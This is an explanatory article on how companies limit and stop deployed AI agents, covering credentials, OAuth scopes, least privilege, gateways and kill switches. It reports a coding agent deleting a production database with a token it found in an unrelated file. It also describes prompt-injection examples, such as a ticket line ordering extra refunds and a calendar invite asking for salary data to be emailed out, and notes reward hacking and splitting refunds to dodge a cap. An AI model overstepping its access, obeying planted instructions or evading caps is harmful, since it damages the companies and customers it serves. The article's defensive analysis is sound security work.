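# Kill switches and permission scoping for deployed AI agents

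## How a deployed agent gets access and acts

Permission scoping and kill switches are two ways a company controls the AI agents it deploys. Permission scoping limits in advance what an agent can read, change or trigger in other software. A kill switch stops a running agent. Both ideas predate AI agents, since companies have long restricted the accounts of employees and programs. Both controls are harder to apply to agents because an agent chooses each step as it runs, partly based on text that strangers may have written, and because one company may now run many agents at once on shared infrastructure.

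An AI agent combines an AI model with software that lets it carry out a task by calling tools. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a database or move money by itself. The software around it, called the harness, sends the model the task and a description of the available tools, reads the output, and carries out any tool call it finds there. A tool call is one request to another system, such as reading an order or issuing a refund. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that "the model proposes" and the surrounding system still has to establish who is calling, decide whether to allow the call, and keep a record. They cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model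 Context Protocol, a common format for offering tools to models.

After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which surveys how seventeen agent frameworks decide when to finish, quotes similar rules from OpenAI's and Anthropic's development kits, under which a run continues until the model produces an output with no tool calls. Anthropic's kit also has a cap on the number of turns. The model's own output therefore normally ends the run, and stopping it sooner requires a control outside the model.

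### Credentials and permissions

Most business systems refuse requests from unknown callers, so the harness attaches a credential (a key, token or session) that identifies the caller and so determines what it may do. The simplest is an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who has it, so the receiving system cannot tell the intended agent from a thief who has copied the key. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, and an administrator assigns it roles. Surapani and colleagues describe a roughly similar arrangement for agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Each agent runs under a service role, and Amazon's access system checks every call against that role's permissions, but the credential does not show which person the agent is working for.

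OAuth tokens can narrow an agent's access. OAuth is a protocol that lets a person or company grant a program part of their access without sharing a password. An authorization server issues a token with scopes, which are short labels such as "files.read" that name what the token's holder may do. But a scope like this covers reading files in general, and doesn't specify the purpose of the task or which documents it requires.

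Checking a credential involves two decisions. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes both terms in its glossary and still supplies much of the field's vocabulary. A permission is a particular form of allowed access, such as reading or writing. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and to which a system traces their use. To revoke is to take back access already granted. An agent can pass authentication and still deserve a refusal, because a valid token shows that a call comes from a known program, not that the requested refund or deletion fits the task.

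Authentication is of little use unless each agent has an agent identity, an account that only it uses. In its security guidance for companies that run agents, Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with a named human owner instead of a shared secret or a reused service account. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also calls for each agent to have its own keys or certificates. If a dozen agents share one key, the receiving system's logs cannot show which of them made a call, and withdrawing the key cuts off all of them.

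Least privilege, another idea from 1975, limits what an identity should be able to do. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced for a university computer security course in Levchenko 2017, *Principles*). Their main reason was that this limits the damage a program can do when it errs. They also expected fewer unintended interactions among privileged programs, and fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

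Two related principles matter nearly as much for agents. The system should refuse any access that hasn't been explicitly permitted. Mistakes then tend to cause refusals that somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions can allow improper access for months. The system should also check every access to every object, and designers should be wary of reusing earlier authorization decisions, because permissions change. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support-ticket agent that keeps relying on stored authorization decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The agent can then call account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

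Least privilege is easier to define for a conventional service account, which runs a stable program against resources known in advance. An agent is useful because it chooses steps that nobody listed beforehand. Surapani and colleagues observe that this tempts developers to give it a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

### One refund from start to finish

A hypothetical company runs twelve agents on one platform. They all use the same model, which the company rents from an AI developer, and send their tool calls through one gateway, a checkpoint that can refuse the calls. One agent reads support tickets and issues refunds. Others match invoices, schedule deliveries or update customer records, and one reconciles each day's refunds with the accounts. A customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The refund goes through the following steps, and it can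 be prevented at every step before the last.

1. The ticket enters a queue and the harness starts a run. The company can take the agent off the queue, in which case no run begins.
2. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the ticket and the descriptions of the tools. If the model's provider rejects the request, or the company closes its own connection to the provider, the agent has no means of choosing a next step.
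3. The model outputs a structured request that names the refund tool, the order number and the amount. At this moment the request is only text. A filter beside the model can reject it on the tool's name or the amount.
4. The harness reads the request. It can drop the request, hold it until a person approves, or end the run. The history of the task is available here, so a check can compare the refund with the ticket that led to it.
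5. The tool's own code prepares the call and attaches the credential. It can reject an amount above the price of the order. Limits on the process in which the code runs, known as a sandbox, can also block the network connection.
6. The gateway receives the call and checks the agent's identity against the action. It can refuse everything from this agent while it passes the calls of the other eleven.
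7. The payment system authenticates the credential and decides whether its holder may refund this order. It can refuse even when a call has slipped past every earlier check.
8. The payment system records the refund and sends the money. The result goes back to the harness, which runs the model again, perhaps to write to the customer.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts an action as executed once its effect is externally visible and the tool can't undo it on its own, such as when a program hands over an email for delivery or captures a payment. After that, the company can only try to reverse the action, such as a refund, by taking a new one. A call that has left the harness but has not yet reached that point is an in-flight action, and it may complete whatever happens to the agent.

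Surapani and colleagues distinguish six places for a check, all within steps 3 to 7. They find that checks closer to the record are harder to bypass than checks closer to the model, but can draw on less of the task's history. For example, the payment system receives a valid credential, an order number and an amount, but no information about the cracked kettle.

### Prompt injection

Step 2 is vulnerable because the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's ticket as one body of text, with no enforced boundary between them. In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in material like the ticket as an instruction. For example, a ticket could end with a line ordering refunds on ten other purchases, and the model might then output ten more requests. Surapani and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with showing that an attacker can do this without using the application,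 by planting the text in a web page, email or document that the model will later read. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity depends on the access the agent holds at that moment, not on how sophisticated the planted text is. They therefore class the attack as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which someone without high privileges induces a program that has them to use them on that person's behalf.

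In the paper's hypothetical example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The model outputs a call to look up the salary and then a call to send the email. A check in the harness refuses both because the user's task covered only reading the calendar and because the calls derive from untrusted text. The check doesn't need to recognise the planted sentence as an attack. If the only check were a gateway in front of the email service, it would receive a valid token and an outside recipient. Unless the token also carried a record of the task, the gateway would have to either block all outside email or let this message through. The example is not a test of a running system, but the same reasoning applies to the refund agent. A gateway rule that only checks whether the agent may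 issue refunds would allow the ten extra refunds as well as the first.

### What "stop" can mean

Stopping the refund agent could mean pausing it, ending its run, revoking its access, or shutting down the model behind it. The term "kill switch" suggests a single button, and the EU AI Act similarly requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that control over an agent is divided among many actors, so a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

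A pause keeps the agent's state so that its work can resume. Frameworks commonly use one while waiting for human approval, and the harness continues the run when the decision arrives. Khan, an independent researcher, tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that involve no model. In all five that offer approval before an action, the pause stopped only the branch awaiting approval, while an action in a parallel branch of the same step went ahead. For example, a refund might still be awaiting a manager's approval when the customer receives a message promising the money. It is less certain how often this happens in practice. With live models, Khan recorded the problem 215 times in 1,200 runs, but not on a benchmark of more natural customer-service tasks, where the models made their changes one at a time.

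A hard stop ends the run immediately, whatever the agent is doing, and may leave a ticket half-handled. It also does not recall actions already in progress. Khan found cancelled runs in which tool calls took effect after the caller was told the run had been cancelled.

Revocation withdraws an agent's credential or permission but can leave its model and harness running. The agent may keep sending requests, but the receiving systems will reject them. Surapani and colleagues recommend a "suspended" state for an agent's identity, distinct from retirement, so that withdrawing access does not delete the account or its records. Revocation works only if it also invalidates tokens already issued, which may otherwise remain valid until they expire. Microsoft therefore asks for a shutdown mechanism that invalidates tokens as well as credentials.

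Shutting down a model stops every agent that depends on it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. If the company in the example had rented Fable 5 and kept no substitute, all twelve of its agents would have stopped, even though the order was unrelated to refunds.

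People who design these controls disagree about which to rely on most. To limit access, some favour giving each agent fixed permissions, some favour working out permissions afresh for each task, and others rely on the model's restraint together with human approval. To stop an agent, some favour revoking its access and others favour cutting off its model, process or network. A company can combine these methods. It might cap each refund at $100, open only the order named in the ticket, send unusual cases to a manager, and keep both a revocable credential and a process that an operator can end. Surapani and colleagues favour layers of this kind because, they argue, no single checkpoint both has the history of the task and controls the final record.

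## Why one agent with broad credentials is a security risk

Suppose the company with twelve agents had saved some set-up work by giving its refund agent an administrator's key, which opens the whole payment system and the customer database. On most days nobody would notice, because the agent would still read tickets and refund broken kettles. But if something went wrong, the key would expose every customer's account rather than a few refunds. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an agent could read, change or destroy in such a failure.

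An agent can often damage more than anyone meant to give it access to. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that it can bring about, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. This includes anything the agent could do with a password in a file it can open, even if nobody gave it the password.

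Broad credentials create four risks that need somewhat different remedies. A mistake by the agent can damage anything its credentials give it access to. An attacker who manipulates the agent can use the same access. Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when one agent holds them all. If several agents share a credential, the company can't tell which one acted or revoke only that agent's access.

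### A mistake reaches everything the credential reaches

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car-rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch during a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to erase the backups too. The next morning, rental firms had no booking records for the customers arriving at their counters.

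PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the token had account-wide access, the maximum available, and that the process for creating it didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Abdelwahab lists tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which customers can narrow further to one environment.

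Abdelwahab's list addresses only part of the complaint because it includes no token for domains alone. A staging token would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have been used to manage the live service's domains. With a production token, the agent could presumably still have deleted the volume there. PocketOS needed a token limited by operation, which would let its holder change domains and nothing else. Railway's OAuth option offers finer permissions, but the company designed it for outside apps that act on a user's behalf.

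Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. It also changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could in its dashboard. An undo period reduces the damage from a mistake without narrowing anyone's permissions. It would have made this incident minor, but it doesn't help when an agent has sent data to a stranger.

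When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, since the model composed the explanation afterwards. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's API treated the agent's request just as it would have treated one from a deployment script. A script runs only the commands its author wrote, so an excessive permission on its token can go unused for years, whereas an agent chooses its own commands and may try any that the token permits.

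### An attacker who steers the agent inherits its access

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

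Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of the user who started it, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Blocking the name of the billing file would not have solved this, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some users had a legitimate reason to send output there. The engineers first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user must give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file does not have one for it.

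An agent is in a similar position but has less protection. The Tymshare user controlled only a file name. A customer writing to the refund agent supplies whole paragraphs, which the model reads alongside the company's instructions, and the agent can issue refunds that the customer can't.

An attacker may not need to trick the agent. In a hypothetical example from May 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, a company gives write access across the file system to an agent that installs software patches. An insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both, regardless of who asks.

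The agencies' main example of a confused deputy is a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation wants the agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors on its own. To reduce friction, it grants the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and sends crafted requests through it. The agent modifies contracts and approves payments, which an ordinary user could not have done. No alert goes off, and the audit log shows a trusted agent at work, which delays detection. Compromising a minor tool was enough because the agent using it already had access to the financial systems.

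The guidance also warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, as with the support-ticket agent described earlier, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In that case, the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds, because the organisation hasn't separated them properly. Checking permissions on every request would not by itself have stopped the procurement agent's payment, because that agent's permission to approve payments was current and genuine. Excessive permissions like this one have to be narrowed.

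An attacker can also steal an agent's credential without manipulating the agent. Drift, a chat agent sold by Salesloft, connected to its customers' sales and support records in Salesforce. The law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens for these connections. Salesforce accepted the tokens from whoever presented them, so the intruders did not need to trick the chatbot. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), reports that the thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from August 8 to at least August 18. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected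 organisations.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was among the victims. The thieves took the text of its support cases in just over three minutes with a single bulk export, according to the trade site Salesforce Ben. People paste passwords and keys into support tickets, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves were mainly after credentials like these. A stolen Drift token could therefore also expose any other system that the keys in those tickets could open.

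Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss. The thieves queried several kinds of Salesforce record, including users, accounts and support cases. Security Boulevard's *Breach of Salesloft Drift OAuth tokens leads to Salesforce data theft* (2025) advises companies to avoid "full access" scopes and to limit which objects, attributes and records each integration can see. If a company had not let Drift read support cases, the thieves could not have exported them, though they could still have taken whatever contact details the chatbot needed. Drift's email integration provides a partial test of this. The thieves held tokens for it too, but Larsen and colleagues report that these could open only the mailboxes a customer had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation. The thieves got into very few accounts that way.

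### Permissions that are harmless alone

Parkinson and colleagues measure excess access using the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers keep code in separate repositories. A user asks it to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository. If the user connects the assistant with a classic personal access token that carries the "repo" scope, it can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. That is about twenty times as many tools as the job requires, and the excess is greater than this count shows because the token works in every repository the user can access.

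Older surveys suggest that granting excess permissions is common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both predate the current use of agents, so they describe the practices that agents inherited rather than agents themselves.

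The GitHub token is dangerous mainly because of what its permissions allow in combination. In 2025 Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, writing for the security company Invariant Labs, reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could steer an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A coding assistant has good reason to read public issues, read private code, and post changes publicly, but together these permissions let a stranger send instructions in and get private code out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". Parkinson and colleagues stress that the danger comes from the combination of permissions, so a reviewer who checks them one by one could approve them all. They write that a fine-grained token with read access to the one repository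 would have prevented the attack.

Granting the permissions at different times doesn't necessarily separate them, because what an agent has read stays in its context after its permission to read expires. If a company withdraws an agent's access to private code at two o'clock and lets it post publicly at three, the agent can still post the code it has read, unless the company has cleared its context in between.

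Dangerous combinations can also form between agents. Suppose the agent that updates customer records writes notes into a shared file, and the delivery agent reads that file and emails outside carriers. Neither of them can both read the customer database and send email, but together they connect the database to the outside world. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such pairs before deployment. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their actions also span enough of the company. To measure the span, Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with departments under the company and teams under departments, and sets the distance between two actions a and b on different resources as

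$$d(a,b) = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

D is the depth of the smallest unit in the tree that contains both resources, and the whole company is at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. For two of the least sensitive resources, the distance is 1/8 if they share a department and 1/2 if they share only the company. The company chooses the distance at which a pair of agents deserves attention.

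Parisel calls this distance a blast radius too, but it doesn't measure how bad an action would be. Reading a database and deleting it are both at distance zero because they concern the same resource. An arrow also doesn't mean that data has passed between two agents. The method screens for configurations that a permission-by-permission review could miss, such as an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve access for others.

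### One credential for several agents

Sharing a credential makes each of these problems worse. Salesforce warns administrators that a company that uses one account for several integrations is probably giving an integration more access than it needs. A shared account must hold every permission that any of its users requires. If twelve agents each need five permissions, with no overlap, the shared account has sixty, and each agent has fifty-five it doesn't need. This can create dangerous combinations that nobody chose, such as when one agent needs to read private records and another needs to send email, and all twelve can therefore do both.

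The shared account also makes misuse harder to spot. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys that organisations share across agents, then act under a trusted identity. Detection tools look for unusual behaviour, but refunds, deliveries, invoices and changes to customer records are all normal for the shared account. If somebody spots a suspicious refund, the company has to either stop all twelve agents or leave the credential working while it investigates.

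Salesforce recommends giving each application a dedicated account that starts with minimal access and has its own audit trail. But separate credentials give less protection if they are all stored in one place. Salesloft's customers had granted Drift access to their separate databases, yet after the theft Google advised them to treat every token stored in or connected to the Drift platform as potentially compromised. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, which shut out the thieves but also cut the connection for customers whose data they had not touched.

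### The case for broad access

The best argument for broad access is that general-purpose agents get tasks that nobody listed in advance. Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with their GitHub example. After getting a summary of issues, the user may ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and then to work on a different repository. A token limited to reading one repository's issues would block both tasks. An agent can also need more access partway through a task, when its first step reveals an unexpected problem. Any fixed set of permissions that covers all of an agent's tasks will therefore tend to be too broad for each one.

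Narrow permissions also keep interrupting the agent's work. Every refusal either ends the job or sends a request to a person, and people who want the work done are likely to approve broad increases in access. A company that bought an agent to save staff time has an obvious reason to grant everything at the start. Hardy saw a similar problem at Tymshare, where each added restriction broke legitimate programs and each added exception opened a hole in programs that had been secure. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators.

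This argument doesn't cover all the broad access that companies grant. PocketOS gained nothing from having a domain token that could also delete databases. It had one because, as Abdelwahab concedes, the easiest way to create a token gave the token more access than the work required.

The six agencies would accept the lost work. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Read strictly, this advice would let few companies use an agent to issue refunds. Parkinson and colleagues accept that an agent's access has to change with its work, but they propose granting extra access when a task needs it and removing it soon afterwards. That seems better, because needing many permissions over a month is no reason to hold them all at once. However, their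 paper reports no experiments and leaves open whether such a system can keep up with real work without constant interruptions.

The incidents suggest that a company often can't rely on a kill switch to limit the damage from an agent with broad access. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the thieves had finished with Cloudflare's data three days before Salesloft revoked the tokens. A kill switch can prevent much of the harm when it builds up over many calls, such as a long run of wrong refunds. But when a single call can delete a database or export every support case, the company has to withhold the permission beforehand.

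## Fixed permissions for each agent, down to fields and actions

One way to withhold dangerous permissions is to list everything an agent may do before it starts work. Each agent gets its own identity and a short list of permissions, and software outside the model refuses any request the list doesn't cover. The list stays the same from task to task until a person changes it. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) both recommend a minimal list as the baseline for agents on their platforms, though they also advise companies to grant temporary permissions for unusual work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports similar advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, published in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions. The centre also warns organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards.

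### Why the rules are outside the model

If a company only instructs the model never to refund more than £100, a prompt injection in a customer's ticket could override that instruction. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions, but they argue against letting the model decide what is allowed. A trained model complies only with some probability, and nobody can verify that it will comply no matter what an attacker writes. The model also leaves no record of a policy decision for an auditor to check. Finally, training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the designers want, and models sometimes learn to satisfy the stand-in while defeating its purpose.

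A rule at a gateway compares the amount in the request with a limit. The wording of the ticket doesn't affect the comparison, and the same request always gets the same result. A manager who has never seen the agent's code can read the list of permissions, and a tester can try requests against it before any customer does. If an auditor asks whether the agent could have read card numbers in March, the company can look up the list in force at the time.

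Most of this argument is about where a company enforces its rules. It would apply equally to permissions worked out for each task, as long as the company enforces them outside the model. A fixed list has the particular advantage that people can review and test it before the agent runs.

Auditing also requires logs that identify the agent. Microsoft recommends that companies record the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action and any user it was acting for. However, Microsoft says the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach a company's email, files and user directory, don't separate agents from other callers. They record an agent as an application, or as a user if the agent has a user account. An administrator has to match the entries against separate sign-in logs to find out which ones came from agents.

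### From whole systems to single values

Surapani and colleagues argue that a company has to apply least privilege to an agent at several levels. A limit at one level can leave a lot of access at the next. For example, an agent with only one tool can still do great damage if that tool accepts any amount. The table lists the levels from broadest to narrowest, then the limits on what comes back to the model and on what the agent passes to others.

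| Level | Example for the refund agent | Where the company can set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| System | The order and payment systems, but not payroll | Accounts and network rules |
| Tool | Look up an order and issue a refund, but not cancel a subscription | The harness or the gateway |
| Record | Orders from the British shop only | Row-level security in the database |
| Field | The order number and amount, but not the card number | Column- or field-level security |
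| Action | Read the order amount, but not change it | Database permissions or OAuth scopes |
| Argument value | Refunds of £100 or less | A gateway rule or the tool's code |
| Returned data | The order without the customer's home address | The tool's code or an output filter |
| Sub-agent | A helper that summarises tickets cannot issue refunds | A narrower credential for the helper |

Databases could limit access to specific records and fields long before agents existed. A database table has a row for each record and a column for each field. Row-level security attaches a condition to the table, such as "the order came from the British shop", and the database applies that condition to every query from the agent's account. Column permissions list the columns that an account may read or change. Business applications such as Salesforce offer an equivalent to column permissions called field-level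 security.

These limits apply whichever tool the agent uses, as long as it connects under its own restricted account. The PostgreSQL database exempts a table's owner from row-level security by default, so the condition would not restrict an agent that connected as the owner. Row-level security can also mislead an agent, because the database leaves out forbidden rows without reporting an error. An agent that can't see a French order may tell the customer that the order doesn't exist.

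A field limit can fail when the tool returns its result. If the order-lookup tool connects under a broader account and returns the whole record, the model receives the card number even if it asked only for the amount. AWS's gateway rules would not normally catch this. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, they can check what an agent sends to a tool, but they can refer to the tool's output only when used with a separate feature called guardrails. The company is safer if it removes the card number in the database or in the tool's code.

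An agent may also hand part of its job to a sub-agent. Surapani and colleagues write that a sub-agent asked to summarise something should not inherit permission to change it. One technique they describe uses macaroons, tokens that a holder can restrict further before passing them on. The refund agent could add "read only" and an expiry time to a copy of its token, then give the copy to a helper that checks delivery records. This works only if the delivery system can interpret and enforce those restrictions.

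### Where OAuth scopes are too coarse

Broad OAuth scopes can give an agent far more access than its job requires. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), published by Auth0, which sells identity software, describes a support agent that issues small goodwill refunds. The billing system's only suitable scope is "billing:write", which also lets the agent refund a $10,000 order, change any customer's payment method and cancel any subscription. The billing system could define a scope for refunds under $50, but Auth0 warns that defining one for every such limit would soon create too many to manage.

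*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell), an internet standard also known as RFC 9396, defines a more detailed alternative in which a program sends the authorization server a structured description of the access it wants. In the main example, the description covers a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", including the merchant's account number, and lists the allowed actions, which are to initiate the payment, check its status and cancel it. The standard has common fields for the location of a resource, the actions, the kinds of data, a specific record and the level of privilege, and system designers can add others.

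The authorization server asks the user to consent to these details, then makes them available to the system that holds the resource, which must enforce them. The authorization server must reject a request that contains an unknown field, so if a developer misspells the name of a field that limits the amount, the request fails instead of going through without the limit.

The format still allows mistakes, because a description that lists several actions and several kinds of data requests every combination of them. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a program that requests "read" and "write" together with "contacts" and "photos" can write to the contacts as well as read them. If the program should only read contacts and write photos, it has to send two separate descriptions. The refund agent also needs separate descriptions, because a single one that covered reading and writing for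 both the order amount and the refund amount would let the agent change what the customer had originally paid.

A fixed cap also requires more work than the payment example suggests. That example authorizes one exact amount, but the refund agent needs a maximum that applies to every refund, so the payment system's designers would have to define a field for the maximum and write the code that enforces it. There is no standard way to tell which of two descriptions requests more, because "write" includes reading in some systems but not in others. The standard also gives programs no way to look up what a given type of description must contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one, but it was still a draft in June 2026.

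### Acting for a user and acting as itself

An agent can act for a user or as itself. A scheduling assistant acts for Alice when she asks it to move her meetings. The refund agent acts as itself when it takes the next ticket from the queue and no employee is signed in. Microsoft calls the first delegated access and the second app-only access.

When an agent acts for a user, its effective permission should be the overlap, or intersection, of three sets:

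$$E = A \cap U \cap C$$

A is everything the organisation has granted to the agent, U is everything the user may do, and C is the organisation's ceiling, the most it allows any agent to do. E is what the agent may do for this user. Suppose a junior clerk asks an agent to handle a refund. The agent may read orders and refund up to £100. The clerk may read orders, refund up to £40 and edit customers' addresses. The ceiling rules out access to card numbers and refunds above £500. The agent can then read orders and refund up to £40 for this clerk. It can't edit addresses, even though the clerk can, because the organisation hasn't granted the agent that permission.

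Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* applies the same rule to the permissions of any application and its user. Even if an administrator lets an application update every profile in the company, an employee can use it to change a colleague's profile only if the employee already has that right. Likewise, in an example from Microsoft's documentation for agents, an assistant with delegated access to Alice's calendar can manage only that calendar.

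AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends a "permission boundary" for every agent's role. The boundary sets a maximum level of access that holds even if the role's own policies contain a mistake or someone later widens them. Without one, an agent with permission to edit policies could increase its own access. AWS also lets an organisation set limits that cover all its agents' accounts at once.

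The intersection blocks the kind of confused deputy that Hardy described. The Tymshare user had no right to write to the billing file, so the system would have refused the write. But the intersection would also have stopped the compiler from recording its usage statistics, since the user presumably had no right to write to that file. The compiler needed to use its own permissions to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output. An agent likewise needs separate credentials for acting as itself and for acting for a user. The harness should choose between them for each call by a fixed rule, because if the model can choose, a planted instruction may cause it to use the broader one.

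The intersection stops users from exceeding their own rights through an agent, but it gives less protection when an attacker manipulates an agent whose user has extensive rights. In the GitHub attack described earlier, the user was entitled to read the private code and to post in public, and the assistant had permission to do both, so the intersection included everything the attacker needed.

It also doesn't suit the refund agent's ordinary work. Customers aren't allowed to issue refunds in the company's payment system, so the overlap between a customer's permissions and the agent's would include no refunds. The agent has to act under its own identity, and the company has to rely on the agent's own permission list to limit what it can do.

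Some companies skip these arrangements and let an agent borrow a user's login. The agent can then do everything the user can, including tasks the user would never have given it. Its actions appear in the logs as the user's, and the company can't block the login without locking the user out too. Auth0 similarly criticizes letting agents inherit all of a user's OAuth scopes. A person with permission to delete customer records may use it carefully twice a year, but an agent with the same permission could use it during any task.

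### A refund policy and three tests

Suppose the company opens a British shop and gives its refund agent there the following policy.

| Rule | Enforced by |
|---|---|
| The agent may read the order number and the amount paid | The order database |
| The agent may write the refund amount and the refund reason | The order database |
| The agent may issue a refund of more than £0 and at most £100 | The gateway |
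| The agent may do nothing else | The database and the gateway |

A customer asks for a refund on a £60 toaster that arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, and the database returns its number and amount. The model outputs a refund request for £60. The gateway finds a rule that allows this agent to use the refund tool for this amount, so it passes the call to the payment system. The agent records the amount and reason in the refund fields.

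In another ticket, the sender asks the agent to confirm the customer's full card number before sending the money. The model outputs a query for the card number, and the database rejects it because the agent's account has no permission to read that column. This restriction doesn't affect honest customers if the payment system can return money to the original card without revealing the number to the agent.

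A third customer wants £250 back for a coffee machine. The gateway refuses the call because the amount exceeds £100, so the payment system never receives it. The harness can then pass the ticket to an employee.

The company should also test a refund of exactly £100. A sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is supposed to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but its code allows only amounts below $500. The code also has no lower limit, so it would allow a negative amount, which a badly written payment tool might treat as a charge. Faults like these are easy to fix, but someone who reads only the plain-English version will not find them.

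The cap has a larger gap, because it applies to each refund separately. After the gateway refuses £250, the model could request two refunds of £100 and one of £50, and each would pass. AWS's gateway rules can check only the input of the current call, so they can't account for earlier refunds unless that input includes a running total. The payment system, which has the full history, would have to enforce a limit per order or per day.

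### How Microsoft and AWS do it

Microsoft manages agents' accounts through Entra Agent ID, part of its identity service, and limits the permissions customers can give agents. According to its documentation, even a customer's own administrator cannot make an agent a Global Administrator or let it change every user account through Microsoft Graph. For narrower access, Microsoft recommends roles on individual resources, such as permission to read one store of keys.

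Microsoft writes that companies can give agents only lower-privileged roles, but the allowed roles include Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator, which cover a company's email system and its shared document sites. Companies also can't assign custom Entra roles to an agent, so if the available roles are all too broad, they have to use other kinds of permission. Microsoft's limit therefore prevents the most dangerous role assignments but falls far short of restricting each agent to the access it needs.

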